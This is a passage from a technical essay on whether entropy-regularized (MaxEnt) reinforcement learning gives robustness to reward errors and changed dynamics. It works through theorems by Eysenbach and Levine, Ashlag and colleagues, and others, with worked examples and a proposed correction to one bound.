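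That result depends on the adversary also halving the penalty, which raises the reward for most actions and so offsets the effect of the shift. If the desired action instead moves from 0 to 1 and the penalty keeps its full weight, the altered reward is lower by 1 − 2a, and the required budget is 17.3. But if the task reward is the same for every action, the MaxEnt policy is a bell curve centered at 0, and its expected reward falls by only 1.

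The bound overstates the loss by a factor of 17 because of actions the agent almost never takes. At a = −10 the reward falls by 21, which the exponential makes enormous, and the uniform reference gives such actions the same weight as actions near 0. A small, ordinary mistake about the best action can therefore fall far outside the robust set when the range of actions is wide.

### What a higher temperature changes

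The disagreement about temperature comes down to one derivative. Write Δ = r − r′ for the cuts and let σ be the softmax distribution proportional to exp(Δ(a)/α). Then

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\alpha\log\sum_a e^{\Delta(a)/\alpha}=H(\sigma),\qquad \frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\alpha\log\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a e^{\Delta(a)/\alpha}=-\mathrm{KL}(\sigma\|\text{uniform}).$$

As the temperature rises, a given error requires more budget when one counts from the sum, because the derivative of the required budget with respect to temperature is an entropy, which is never negative. The same error requires less when one counts from the average, since the derivative is then the negative of a KL divergence. The two derivatives differ by log |A|, the same constant that separates the two guarantees.

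Ashlag and colleagues prove that the normalized set grows with temperature for a bonus on state entropy, and say that policy entropy appears to behave similarly. The derivative above confirms this for policy entropy within each state. Their proof applies Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction at one step, but the theorem is still correct because the quantity to be bounded is minus a KL divergence.

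Ashlag and colleagues also work out the required budget at extreme temperatures. As the temperature approaches zero, the required budget approaches the largest cut anywhere, so a budget of ε covers any reward in which no cut exceeds ε. As the temperature approaches infinity, the required budget approaches the average cut, so a very large cut in one place is acceptable if gains elsewhere make up for it. They compare the two extremes to limits on the largest error and on the total error. The comparison is loose because gains can be any size at both extremes and offset losses at high temperatures, whereas a true limit on total error would count gains as errors too.

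Brekelmans and colleagues show the same change in shape for two actions with values of 1.1 and 0.8. At a temperature of 10, the boundary of the set is nearly a straight line, and at low temperatures it approaches a right angle.

A larger set isn't automatically better, because its guaranteed return is lower. For the bandit with a uniform reference:

| Temperature α | Guarantee at zero budget | Largest cut to better arm if the other gains 1 | Guarantee if better arm pays 1.9 | Guarantee if better arm pays 0 |
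|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.717 | 0.312 | 1.664 | 0.054 |
| 1 | 1.620 | 0.490 | 1.569 | 0.186 |
| 2 | 1.562 | 0.664 | 1.511 | 0.322 |
| 10 | 1.512 | 0.909 | 1.462 | 0.463 |

The last two columns show the zero-budget guarantee minus the required budget, with the worse arm's reward still at 1. When the better arm loses only 0.1, the guarantee is highest at the lowest temperature. When it loses all its reward, the guarantee is highest at the highest temperature. A designer who expects small errors therefore has no robustness reason to raise the temperature, even though doing so enlarges the robust set.

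### Adversaries that know where the agent goes

For policy entropy, the worst-case reward cuts in each state depend only on the action probabilities there, not on how often the agent visits it. Ashlag and colleagues describe policy entropy as protection against a locally informed adversary. They prove a matching theorem for state entropy, where the adversary uses global information about how often the agent visits each state.

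Let Δ^π(s) be the cut in state s, averaged over the policy's actions, let S be the number of states, and let d be the distribution of the agent's visits. With a budget ε, the set and the exact worst case are

$$\alpha\log\frac1S\sum_s e^{\Delta^\pi(s)/\alpha}\le\epsilon,\qquad \min_{r'}\mathbb{E}[r']=\mathbb{E}[r]+\alpha\bigl(H(d)-\log S\bigr)-\epsilon.$$

The proof uses the same conjugate argument as for actions, but applies it to states. It treats d as a probability distribution, although d as Ashlag and colleagues define it sums to 1/(1 − γ). The returns in the formula are therefore averages per step, and at a discount factor of 0.99, multiplying them by 100 gives total returns.

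In the three-state task, the adversaries differ under a policy that always goes left when p = 1 and chooses evenly between the interchangeable actions in the other states. At α = 1 and a zero budget, the policy-entropy adversary cuts the reward for going left by 0.693 and leaves the reward in the good state unchanged. With γ = 0.9, the agent spends 52.6% of its discounted time at the start and 47.4% in the good state. The state-entropy adversary cuts the rewards in those two states by 0.457 and 0.351, and offsets the cuts by raising the reward in the bad state, which the agent never visits.

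Ashlag and colleagues draw the state-entropy set for a task with two states and a budget of 0.5. If one state's reward stays the same, the other's can fall by up to 0.569 at temperature α = 0.1 and 0.832 at α = 1, approaching 1 at very high temperatures. As the temperature rises, the set covers larger losses concentrated in one state. A designer would expect this kind of error if one region of the task turned out to be worthless.

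The set for state entropy depends on the policy because Δ^π(s) averages over the policy's own actions, so a reward error can be inside the set for one policy and outside it for another. The condition for policy entropy, applied separately in each state, avoids this problem.

### Rewards that differ without mattering

The size of a set can also mislead because many of its members are equivalent. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) study this through potential-based reward shaping in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path, these terms cancel except for the one at the start, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

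Liu and colleagues show that the usual robust sets contain whole families of rewards that lead to the same best policy, and propose keeping one reward from each family. This can remove up to one dimension of the set for each state. In a bandit, which has a single state, the only redundant direction is a uniform shift of all the rewards. The two ways of counting the entropy bonus differ by such a shift, α log |A|, so the choice between them can't affect which policy is best.

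Liu and colleagues also prove that removing the redundant rewards leaves every policy's worst-case return unchanged. This requires the shaping terms to add up to zero, so any reward removed at one step must be added back at another. In their example, two actions lead to the same next state, and each has a reward between 0 and 1, so the worst case is 0 for every policy. If one keeps only the difference between the two rewards and sets the second to 0, the worst case becomes minus the probability of the first action, unless a later reward makes up for the change. They meet this requirement by assuming a common start state with a potential of zero.

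Their result therefore affects how to describe the robust set and how efficiently an algorithm can search it, but it doesn't extend the guarantee to any new error. In a small grid world, they found that a persistent share of an explicit adversary's updates went to redundant directions, and that removing those directions raised the worst-case return. Ordinary MaxEnt training has no explicit adversary, so it doesn't have this problem. The paper still lists the entropy set with a sum and the KL set with an average, so both ways of counting remain in use.

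### Starting from the errors instead

So far, the reward used in training has determined which reward errors the policy covers. A designer might instead start with a collection of plausible rewards and want a policy that does well under all of them. Eysenbach and Levine prove that for any such collection, there is a reward whose MaxEnt policy is an optimal robust policy for it.

The proof takes an optimal robust policy π\* and trains on the reward r = log π\*. At α = 1, the MaxEnt objective for any policy π is then minus its total KL divergence from π\*, which is highest when π = π\*. But writing down this reward requires knowing π\*, so the robust problem must already be solved. The same argument works for any policy, including a terrible one, so it has little to do with robustness. If the robust policy never takes some action, the reward for that action is minus infinity, which the main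 theorem doesn't allow. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that finding the reward still requires robust optimization, and suggest that the computation might be shared across later uses.

They also propose a method that doesn't need the answer in advance. It looks for a training reward r\* whose zero-budget set, counted from the sum, contains every reward on the list:

$$\sum_a e^{r^*(a)-r'(a)}\le1\quad\text{for every }r'\text{ on the list.}$$

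The MaxEnt objective under r\* is then a lower bound on the policy's worst return over the list, and the method chooses r\* and the policy together to maximize this bound. r\* is a pessimistic summary of the list because it must lie below every listed reward for every action.

Suppose a designer knows that one arm of the bandit gives a reward of 2 and the other 1, but not which arm is which. The best r\* assigns 0.687 to both arms. The resulting policy chooses evenly between them, which is the correct robust policy, and its expected reward is 1.5 in either case. The bound guarantees only 1.380, because the set around r\* contains many reward functions besides the two the designer considers possible.

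Eysenbach and Levine tested the method on ten bandit problems, each with five arms and five possible reward functions drawn from a normal distribution. They scored each policy by its worst expected reward as a fraction of the best achievable. Their method averaged 0.91, compared with 0.60 for a uniform policy and 0.56 for a policy that was optimal for the lowest listed reward of each arm.

The result suggests that the lower bound is often tight enough to lead to a good policy. It isn't evidence that ordinary MaxEnt training would do as well, because the method used all five rewards to build a special training reward, and the test included no agent trained with an entropy bonus on just one of them. For problems this small, a linear program can find the exact robust policy. The scores depend on constants that the experimenters added to make all rewards positive, and a larger constant for every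 reward would have moved all three averages closer to 1.

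## From reward errors to changed dynamics: the theorem and its proof

When the dynamics change, a policy visits different states, so the state-by-state argument for reward errors no longer works. Eysenbach and Levine handle this by rewriting a change in the dynamics as a change in the reward. Their Theorem 4.2 gives a lower bound on the return in the altered environment. The printed bound is too high because the proof omits a term. A weaker bound still holds, but making the policy more random does not directly raise it.

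### The theorem and its conditions

Let P be the transition kernel in training and P′ the altered one. Episodes last T steps without discounting, and the temperature is 1. The theorem requires the reward r to be positive for every state and action, and the entropy of the next state, H(P(·|s,a)), to be finite. A deterministic simulator with continuous states fails the second condition because its next-state entropy is minus infinity.

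The agent trains on the pessimistic reward instead of r:

$$\bar r(s,a)=\frac1T\log r(s,a)+H(P(\cdot|s,a)).$$

In the theorem, some positive budget ε exists such that every policy π satisfies

$$\min_{P'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P'}\Bigl[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]\;\ge\;T\exp\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Bigl[\sum_t \bar r(s_t,a_t)+H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\Bigr]\Bigr),$$

where the minimum runs over all kernels P′ with

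$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Bigl[\sum_t\log\sum_{a,s'}\frac{P(s'|s_t,a)}{P'(s'|s_t,a)}\Bigr]\le\epsilon.$$

The left side of this condition is the budget that P′ requires. With continuous states and actions, the inner sum becomes an integral. The printed inequality also adds the policy's entropy to the return on its left side, but the proof bounds only the return, so the inequality here omits the entropy.

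As with rewards, the budget applies to the whole episode. Corollary 4.2.1 covers a smaller set of dynamics, the same for all policies, in which the logarithm is at most ε/T in every state.

### What the pessimistic reward favours

The logarithm penalizes occasional low rewards heavily. Suppose a steady policy earns 0.6 at each of ten steps, while an uneven policy earns 1 at nine steps and 0.001 at the tenth. The uneven policy has the higher return, 9.001 against 6. But the bound depends on the geometric mean of the rewards, which is about 0.50 for the uneven policy and 0.6 for the steady one.

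A reward of 0 has no finite logarithm, so the three-state task breaks the theorem's conditions. A designer can add a constant to every reward to avoid this, but a larger constant shrinks the differences between log rewards. The log reward in the good state is 0.693 higher than elsewhere if the constant is 1, but only 0.010 higher if it is 100.

Dividing by T also weakens the reward relative to the entropy bonus. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between rewards of 2 and 1 in a 100-step task, and the choice doesn't affect what happens next. An agent trained on the theorem's reward picks the better action with probability 0.502. When Eysenbach and Levine describe how to use the theorem, they recommend log r plus the transition entropy, without the division, which is a reward the theorem doesn't cover. An agent trained on that reward picks the better action with probability 0.667.

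Transition entropy is an odd term to include in a pessimistic reward, because it rewards the agent for making the environment unpredictable. A single transition with two equally likely next states adds 0.693 to the training objective, as much as doubling the reward at every step of the episode.

### The proof

Write R for the total reward in an episode. The proof starts with importance weights, which express an average under one distribution as a weighted average under another. Each episode gets the weight ∏ P′/P, the ratio of its probabilities under the two kernels. The policy's own probabilities cancel, because the same policy acts in both environments. This gives

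$$\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P'}[R]\ge\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Bigl[R\prod_t\frac{P'(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}{P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}\Bigr].$$

The two sides are equal if every transition possible under P′ is also possible under P. Otherwise the right side omits some episodes, which can only lower it because rewards are positive.

Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Applying it to the average over episodes turns the product into a sum:

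$$\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P'}[R]\ge\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Bigl[\log R-\sum_t\Delta_t\Bigr],\qquad \Delta_t=\log\frac{P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}{P'(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}.$$

Applying Jensen's inequality again, to the average reward within an episode, gives log R ≥ log T + (1/T) Σ log r. The right side describes an agent that still acts in the training environment and earns (1/T) log r at each step, from which the adversary subtracts Δ. Eysenbach and Levine call this a trick for analyzing changed dynamics as perturbations to the reward.

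The adversary must choose Δ to minimize this expression within the budget, while ensuring that the next-state probabilities add up to 1 for every action. The proof replaces the budget limit with a penalty of the same form and drops the constraint on probabilities. Dropping this constraint is safe in a lower bound because it only gives the adversary more options. The paper's justification is that adding a constant to Δ leaves the objective unchanged, but this is not sufficient because each action may need a different constant.

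What remains is the conjugate relation from the reward theorem, applied to pairs of an action and a next state:

$$\min_\Delta\Bigl[-\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}[\Delta]+\log\sum_{a,s'}e^{\Delta(a,s')}\Bigr]=H(\pi(\cdot|s))+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[H(P(\cdot|s,a))\bigr].$$

The policy's entropy and the transition entropy enter the theorem at this step. Summing over time and taking exponentials gives the printed bound.

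### How large the budget is

The theorem asserts that a suitable ε exists without giving its size. Eysenbach and Levine recognize that a tiny ε would make the result vacuous, and address this in Lemma 4.3. They argue that the adversary's best choice uses the whole budget, because the objective is linear in Δ. They then solve for the budget:

$$\epsilon=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Bigl[\sum_t-\log P'(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)-\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\Bigr].$$

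With discrete states, the term containing P′ can't be negative, so ε is at least the policy's total entropy over the episode. That term is a cross-entropy, because the next states come from P, although it is labeled the entropy of P′ in the proof. The inequality holds either way.

They conclude that the robust set is substantial and grows as the policy becomes more random. In a plain-language account of the work, Eysenbach likewise writes that putting more weight on entropy covers a larger set of dynamics.

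### A constant reward

A simple case shows that the printed bound can't be right. Let every state and action pay the same reward c. Every policy then earns cT under any dynamics, so the adversary is powerless. On the right side of the theorem, the log rewards add up to log c, and the bound becomes

$$cT\exp\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Bigl[\sum_t H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))+H(P(\cdot|s_t,a_t))\Bigr]\Bigr).$$

This exceeds cT whenever the total entropy is positive. If c = 1, T = 10 and the agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, with deterministic results, the return is 10 and the bound is 10,240.

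Adding the policy's entropy to the left side, as the printed theorem does, doesn't rescue it. For a total entropy h above 0, cT eʰ is greater than cT + h whenever cT is at least 1. Very small rewards can pass the test, but only because the left side then consists mostly of entropy instead of reward. (Ashlag and colleagues use a constant reward to rule out an exact equality between regularization and worst-case dynamics, which is a separate claim.)

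The theorem can otherwise hold only vacuously, because no environment meets its conditions. A probability can't exceed 1, so with discrete states the ratios P/P′ add up to at least 1 for each action. Every valid P′ therefore requires a budget of at least log |A| per step. If ε is smaller, no environment qualifies, which Lemma 4.3 was meant to rule out.

In continuous tasks, the printed bound depends on the choice of units, as the reward set did. Switching a one-dimensional state from metres to centimetres multiplies the bound by 100 per step, although the agent's return does not change.

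### The missing term

The error lies in the step that replaces the budget limit with a penalty. A limit of the form "required budget ≤ ε" becomes a penalty equal to the required budget minus ε. The proof keeps the required budget and drops −ε. With the term restored, the theorem reads

$$\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P'}[R]\ge\log T+\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Bigl[\sum_t\bar r(s_t,a_t)+H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\Bigr]-\epsilon.$$

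The same mistake matters little in the reward theorem, where a designer can set ε to zero without emptying the set. The designer can't do this with the dynamics, because raising the probability of one next state lowers the probability of another.

The conjugate relation shows how much budget a valid P′ requires. For any choice of Δ, the logarithm in the relation is at least the average of Δ plus the two entropies. Under P, the average of Δ is the KL divergence of P from P′. Summing over the episode gives

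$$\text{required budget}\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Bigl[\sum_t H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))+H(P(\cdot|s_t,a_t))+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P(\cdot|s_t,a_t)\|P'(\cdot|s_t,a_t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Because KL divergence is never negative, any budget ε that admits even one environment is at least as large as the total entropy. Subtracting ε therefore removes everything the entropy terms added. With the formula for ε in Lemma 4.3, the cancellation is exact, and only the log rewards, log T and minus the KL divergence remain. The quantity that the lemma uses as evidence for a large robust set also measures the omitted term.

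A version of the three-state task with two-step episodes shows the effect on actual policies. We add 1 to every reward so that all are positive. The agent earns 1 at the start, then 2 in the good state or 1 in the bad state, for a return of 3 or 2. Left leads to the good state with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. The adversary has a budget of 1.946, just enough to change these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4.

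| Policy | Chance of left | Return in training | Worst return within the budget | Printed guarantee | Guarantee after subtracting ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 2.90 | 2.53 | 3.78 | 0.54 |
| MaxEnt on the pessimistic reward | 0.569 | 2.56 | 2.39 | 13.30 | 1.90 |
| Even | 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.37 | 13.17 | 1.88 |

All three printed guarantees exceed 3, the highest return possible in any environment. (The MaxEnt and even policies also choose evenly at the second step, where the action doesn't matter.) The corrected guarantees are valid, and the MaxEnt policy still has the highest one because the correction subtracts the same ε from every policy's guarantee. In that narrow sense, training on the pessimistic reward maximizes a lower bound on the worst case.

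But the bound ranks the policies badly. The policy that always goes left has the lowest corrected guarantee but the highest worst-case return. Its guarantee is low because the bound is especially loose for deterministic policies, not because the adversary can do more damage to them.

The required budget is also a strange measure of distance. In this example, the unaltered environment requires a budget of 2.079, but only 1.946 is available, so it isn't in its own robust set. The environment that requires the least has probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The reward set counted from the sum has the same problem.

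These objections are derived from the formulas in the preprint, not from a published critique. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2022, and the conference's record carries no erratum. In the abstract, Eysenbach and Levine claim only that MaxEnt RL maximizes a lower bound on a robust objective, which is compatible with the corrected formula. There appears to be no published reply discussing the missing term. Ashlag and colleagues cite the result as an established lower bound, though their own version keeps the budget.

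### The linear-Gaussian example

Eysenbach and Levine illustrate the theorem with a state and an action that both lie between −10 and 10. The next state is a linear function of the two plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The adversary shifts the next state by β and raises the standard deviation to √2. In their calculation, the required budget per step is

$$\tfrac12\beta^2+\log(8\sqrt\pi)+\log 20,$$

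which is 5.65 nats when the shift is zero. The calculation has two arithmetic slips. The ratio of the two bell curves has a factor of √2 where the paper has 2, and the integral over the next state is 2√π where the paper uses 4√π. The corrected budget is ½β² + log(20√(8π)), or 4.61 nats with no shift, provided that the bell curves lie well inside the interval.

The entropy available to offset this is smaller. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 has an entropy of 1.42 nats, and an action spread evenly over an interval of length 20 has 3.00 nats. The total is at most 4.41 nats per step, so the corrected bound loses at least 0.19 nats per step even when the adversary only adds noise. Over ten steps, the guarantee falls to 14% of what it would be if the entropy and the budget cancelled exactly. A policy that concentrates on fewer actions has less entropy and an even lower guarantee.

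They also observe that the budget would be infinite if the altered noise had the same spread as the original, so the adversary must make the environment noisier. Within the stated interval the integral is finite, but the unaltered dynamics still require a budget of log 400, or 5.99 nats, per step. Measured by the required budget, a noisier environment is therefore closer to the original than the original itself is.

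### What survives

The proof is sound up to the first use of Jensen's inequality. Stopping there gives a bound without a budget or a special training reward:

$$\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P'}[R]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}[\log R]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Bigl[\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P(\cdot|s_t,a_t)\|P'(\cdot|s_t,a_t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The last term is the KL divergence between the distributions of whole episodes in the two environments. The bound requires only a positive return and holds for every policy, including deterministic ones. It is never lower than the corrected theorem's bound, and it passes the constant-reward test because it gives at most cT.

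The bound does not include policy entropy. In the two-step task, suppose the adversary changes the chance of reaching the good state from 0.9 to 0.3 for left, and from 0.1 to 0.7 for right. Always going left then returns 2.3 and the even policy returns 2.5, so randomness helps. But the KL divergence is 0.794 for both policies, and the bound guarantees a return of 1.30 for always going left and 1.11 for the even policy. Neither guarantee is useful here, because every policy returns at least 2.

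Randomness can still affect the bound indirectly, by changing how often the agent takes the actions whose results have changed. If the adversary alters only left, from 0.9 to 0.3, the even policy incurs half as much KL divergence as always going left. Its guarantee rises to 1.65, above the latter's 1.30. The even policy actually returns 2.2 and always going left returns 2.3, so the bound now errs in the opposite direction, favouring the even policy.

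For a given divergence per step, the bound is less informative on longer tasks. A divergence of 0.01 nats at each of 100 steps reduces the guarantee to 37% of its original value. At 0.1 nats per step, it falls to about 0.005%.

If a new obstacle blocks a transition that the agent makes in training, P′ gives that transition a probability of zero and the KL divergence is infinite. The guarantee then falls to zero for any policy with some chance of making that transition, even if most of its routes remain open. If the agent visits the affected state, the change is also outside the set in Theorem 4.2 for every finite ε. The theorem therefore can't explain its motivating example, in which an agent that knows many routes gets past a new wall.

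### Limitations the authors state

Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their robust set differs from those normally used in robust reinforcement learning, which leaves open whether their guarantee extends to those sets. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) explains that researchers now often define such sets by a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, or by an f-divergence, a family that includes KL. These sets fit statistical uncertainty better than simple intervals around each probability, and they support stronger guarantees.

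The surviving bound gives a partial answer for KL divergence. If the divergence over an episode is at most κ, the return is at least e^{−κ} times the geometric mean of the training return. This holds for every policy, so it does not favor MaxEnt training. A Wasserstein set can include a small shift that makes some transitions impossible, which reduces the bound to zero.

They recognize another limitation in the pessimistic reward, which includes a transition entropy that depends on the dynamics. A designer may not know the dynamics and would have to estimate them. When the noise is the same everywhere, they suggest treating this entropy as a constant, which can't affect the choice of policy. They also say MaxEnt RL is less general than some earlier robust methods, and they don't claim it outperforms algorithms built for robustness.

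### A version that keeps the budget

Ashlag and colleagues follow a similar route with state entropy in their Theorem 3.3. They apply importance weights to the distribution of visited states instead of whole episodes. Let d and d′ be the shares of time that the policy spends in each state under the original and altered dynamics, and let S be the number of states. With returns expressed as averages per step, the guarantee is

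$$\min_{P'}\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P'}[r]\ge\exp\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}[\log r]+\alpha\bigl(H(d)-\log S\bigr)-\epsilon\Bigr),$$

for all P′ that satisfy

$$\alpha\log\frac1S\sum_s\Bigl(\frac{d(s)}{d'(s)}\Bigr)^{1/\alpha}\le\epsilon.$$

Keeping the budget in the guarantee and using an average over states in the condition fixes the earlier problems. The unaltered environment then requires a budget of exactly zero. A constant reward causes no contradiction, because H(d) is at most log S and the right side is at most c. The designer trains on log r without dividing by the task length or estimating the transition entropy.

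The entropy term still lowers the guarantee, but by less when the policy is more even, and the robust set also changes. Suppose an agent spends 90% of its time in one of two states. With α = 1 and a zero budget, the robust set contains every environment in which that share is between 50% and 90%, and the guarantee is 69% of the geometric mean reward. If the agent instead divides its time evenly, the guarantee rises to the full geometric mean, but the set contains only environments that leave the even division unchanged. Higher state entropy therefore improves the guarantee by reducing the range of changes it has to cover.

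Ashlag and colleagues then add policy entropy at the same temperature. The robust set doesn't change, because the policy's action probabilities cancel when the same policy acts in both environments. The exponent, however, falls by

$$\alpha\bigl(\log|A|-\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}[H(\pi(\cdot|s))]\bigr),$$

which is zero only if the policy is uniform in every state it visits. With four actions and α = 1, a policy that takes one action with probability 0.9 and splits the rest evenly loses 0.951 nats. Its guarantee drops to 39% of the figure for state entropy alone.

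This comparison is between two lower bounds, so a looser bound doesn't show that the policy performs worse. Ashlag and colleagues do not claim their bound is tight, and they report that policy entropy often helped in their experiments.

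## Why policy entropy alone cannot cover changed dynamics

The entropy-regularized objective equals a worst-case return when only the reward changes, but the known results for changed dynamics are lower bounds. Ashlag and colleagues prove that these bounds cannot be tightened into an equality, because how much a changed transition lowers the return depends on the rewards, and an entropy bonus does not depend on them.

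### The impossibility theorem

Let Ω(π, P) be a regularizer that depends only on the policy and the training kernel and is not zero everywhere. Policy entropy, state entropy and the KL penalty all fit this description. Theorem 4.1 of Ashlag and colleagues states that no set of kernels 𝒫(P, π) satisfies

$$\min_{P'\in\mathcal{P}(P,\pi)}\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P'}[r]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}[r]+\Omega(\pi,P)$$

for every reward function, with returns expressed as averages per step. The set may depend on the policy and the training kernel, but not on the reward.

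The proof uses a reward that equals c in every state. The agent then earns c under any kernel, so both the minimum on the left and the expected reward on the right are c. Ω(π, P) must therefore be 0 for every policy and kernel, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument doesn't apply to the reward theorem, because an adversary who controls the reward can lower it even when it is constant.

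The equality fails when rewards vary as well as when they are constant. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the loss from a changed kernel by ten but leaves the entropy term unchanged. In the three-state task with α = 1, the MaxEnt policy goes left with probability 0.711 and earns 1.37 if the kernel is reversed. If the reward in the good state is 10 instead of 1, the MaxEnt policy goes left with probability 0.9999 and earns about 0.006 after the reversal, while the even policy would earn 23.7. A designer could raise the temperature along with the rewards, but the regularizer would then depend on the reward.

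Lower bounds are still possible, but a bound of the form "return plus Ω" is useful only if rewards are capped, because a fixed entropy term can't limit a loss that grows with the reward. Ashlag and colleagues avoid this problem by proving a state-entropy bound that uses the logarithm of the reward, so the guarantee scales with the rewards. They describe this bound as the most one can expect from this approach.

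The theorem also allows a random policy to do well in a particular task, as the even policy does here. Ashlag and colleagues also prove that in other tasks, entropy regularization can make a policy's unluckiest episodes arbitrarily worse.

### Same entropy, different exposure

Consider a task with a good state and a bad state, in which the agent starts in either with equal probability. It has two actions with identical effects, so the MaxEnt policy chooses evenly in both states and has an entropy of 0.693 nats. The adversary may lower the chance of moving to the good state by up to 0.05, from either state and after either action. With γ = 0.9, three versions of the task compare as follows:

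| Reward in good and bad state | Chance that the next state is good, from good and from bad | Gap between the states' values | Return in training | Worst return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 4.55 |
| 1, 0 | 0.9, 0.1 | 3.57 | 5 | 3.39 |

The MaxEnt objective at α = 1 is 11.93 in every row because the return and the total entropy don't change between rows. The worst case differs because of the value gap, which is the agent's expected return from the good state minus that from the bad state. In the last version the agent tends to stay in its current state, so one bad transition reduces its reward for several steps. The agent loses γ × 0.05 × the gap per step, and the discounted number of steps is 10, so the total losses are 0, 0.45 and 1.61.

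### Penalties that include values

In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor extend their penalty for reward errors to errors in the kernel. Write ‖π_s‖ for the Euclidean length of the vector of action probabilities in state s. It is 1 for a deterministic policy and 0.707 for an even choice between two actions. Suppose the vector of reward errors in each state has length at most η, and the table of kernel errors, with one entry for each action and next state, has length at most β. The worst-case value v of a policy then satisfies

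$$v(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\bigl[r(s,a)+\gamma v(s')\bigr]-\eta\,\|\pi_s\|-\gamma\beta\,\|v\|\,\|\pi_s\|.$$

The reward penalty, η‖π_s‖, depends only on the policy and favors more random policies, much like an entropy bonus. The kernel penalty also includes ‖v‖, the length of the vector of state values. Derman and colleagues call Eysenbach and Levine's result for dynamics a weak duality that applies to specific sets.

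Their own formula, however, allows altered kernels whose probabilities don't add up to 1, as Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*. In the first row of the table, if each next-state probability can fall by 0.05 with no compensating rise, a tenth of the total probability is lost at every step. The worst return would then be 2.63, although the agent earns 5 under every valid kernel.

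Kumar and colleagues require the errors for each action to sum to zero, which changes the kernel penalty to

$$\gamma\beta\,\kappa(v)\,\|\pi_s\|,\qquad \kappa(v)=\min_{\omega}\|v-\omega\|,$$

where ω is a single number subtracted from the value of every state. The new factor κ(v) measures how much values differ between states. It is zero when all states are worth the same, so the corrected formula passes the constant-reward test.

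Whether randomness helps depends on whether the adversary's limit applies to each action separately or to all the actions in a state together. Kumar and colleagues show that if each action has its own limit, the penalty for an action is γβκ(v) regardless of the policy, so some deterministic policy is optimal. The adversary in the table has this kind of limit. If all the actions in a state share one limit, the penalty still contains the factor ‖π_s‖, and spreading probability over several actions forces the adversary to spread its changes too.

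Even with a shared limit, the best policy gives zero probability to any action whose value falls below a cutoff, so it isn't a softmax. Kumar and colleagues call this a threshold policy. For example, let w = η + γβκ(v) be the total weight on ‖π_s‖, and suppose two actions have long-run values of 2 and 1. The robust policy always takes the better action for any w up to 1, but takes it with probability 0.689 at w = 2. The weight w acts like a temperature, except that it depends on the spread of values and changes when the rewards or dynamics do.

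Knowing the penalty also saves computation. Derman and colleagues evaluated a policy on a 5-by-5 grid in 0.02 seconds with their formula, compared with 54.8 seconds when they solved for the worst case numerically at every update. Ordinary evaluation took 0.008 seconds. Both robust methods gave the same value, but they would also share the error in the set of kernels, so comparing them can't reveal it.

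### Linear systems with quadratic costs

Engineers often model a system as linear, with costs quadratic in the state and control. For these problems, one can calculate exactly how the entropy bonus changes the controller. Wang, Zariphopoulou and Zhou (2018), in *Exploration versus exploitation in reinforcement learning*, solve the problem in continuous time and prove that the best policy is Gaussian and that its mean is the control that would be optimal without the bonus. The temperature affects only the variance.

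A simple system shows why. Let the state x change at the rate gx + u, where u is the control and g is the system's own growth rate. The reward rate is −½(x² + u²), discounted at a rate ρ. If the value function is −½kx² plus a constant, the softmax policy is

$$\pi(u|x)\;\propto\;\exp\Bigl(\frac{-\tfrac12u^2-kxu}{\alpha}\Bigr),$$

which is a Gaussian with mean −kx and variance α. Its variance is the same in every state, and so is its entropy. The bonus therefore adds only a constant to the value function, and k solves the usual equation, k² + (ρ − 2g)k − 1 = 0, in which the temperature doesn't appear. The number k is the controller's gain, which determines how strongly it pushes the state back toward zero.

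With g = 0 and ρ = 0.1, the gain is 0.951 at every temperature. If the real system has a growth rate of 1.2, the average state under this controller grows at a rate of 0.249 instead of shrinking, and the discounted cost is infinite unless the state starts at zero. A gain of 2 would have kept the system stable, but no temperature produces that gain.

Wang and colleagues show that the noise also lowers the ordinary return by α/(2ρ), regardless of the linear system's details. At α = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the loss is 5. In the example, the loss is the same for any altered growth rate that keeps the return finite, so the entropy bonus makes the controller worse under every such change.

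This result applies to a controller computed from a known model. Wang and colleagues include the entropy bonus to encourage exploration when the model is unknown, and better exploration could still lead to a better controller. The separation between mean and variance can also fail in nonlinear tasks. If the best amount of noise varies from state to state, the entropy varies too, and the bonus can also change the mean action.

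### Risk-sensitive control

An older approach protects against changed dynamics by altering how the agent evaluates uncertain outcomes. A risk-sensitive agent replaces the average value of the next state with an exponential average that gives more weight to bad outcomes:

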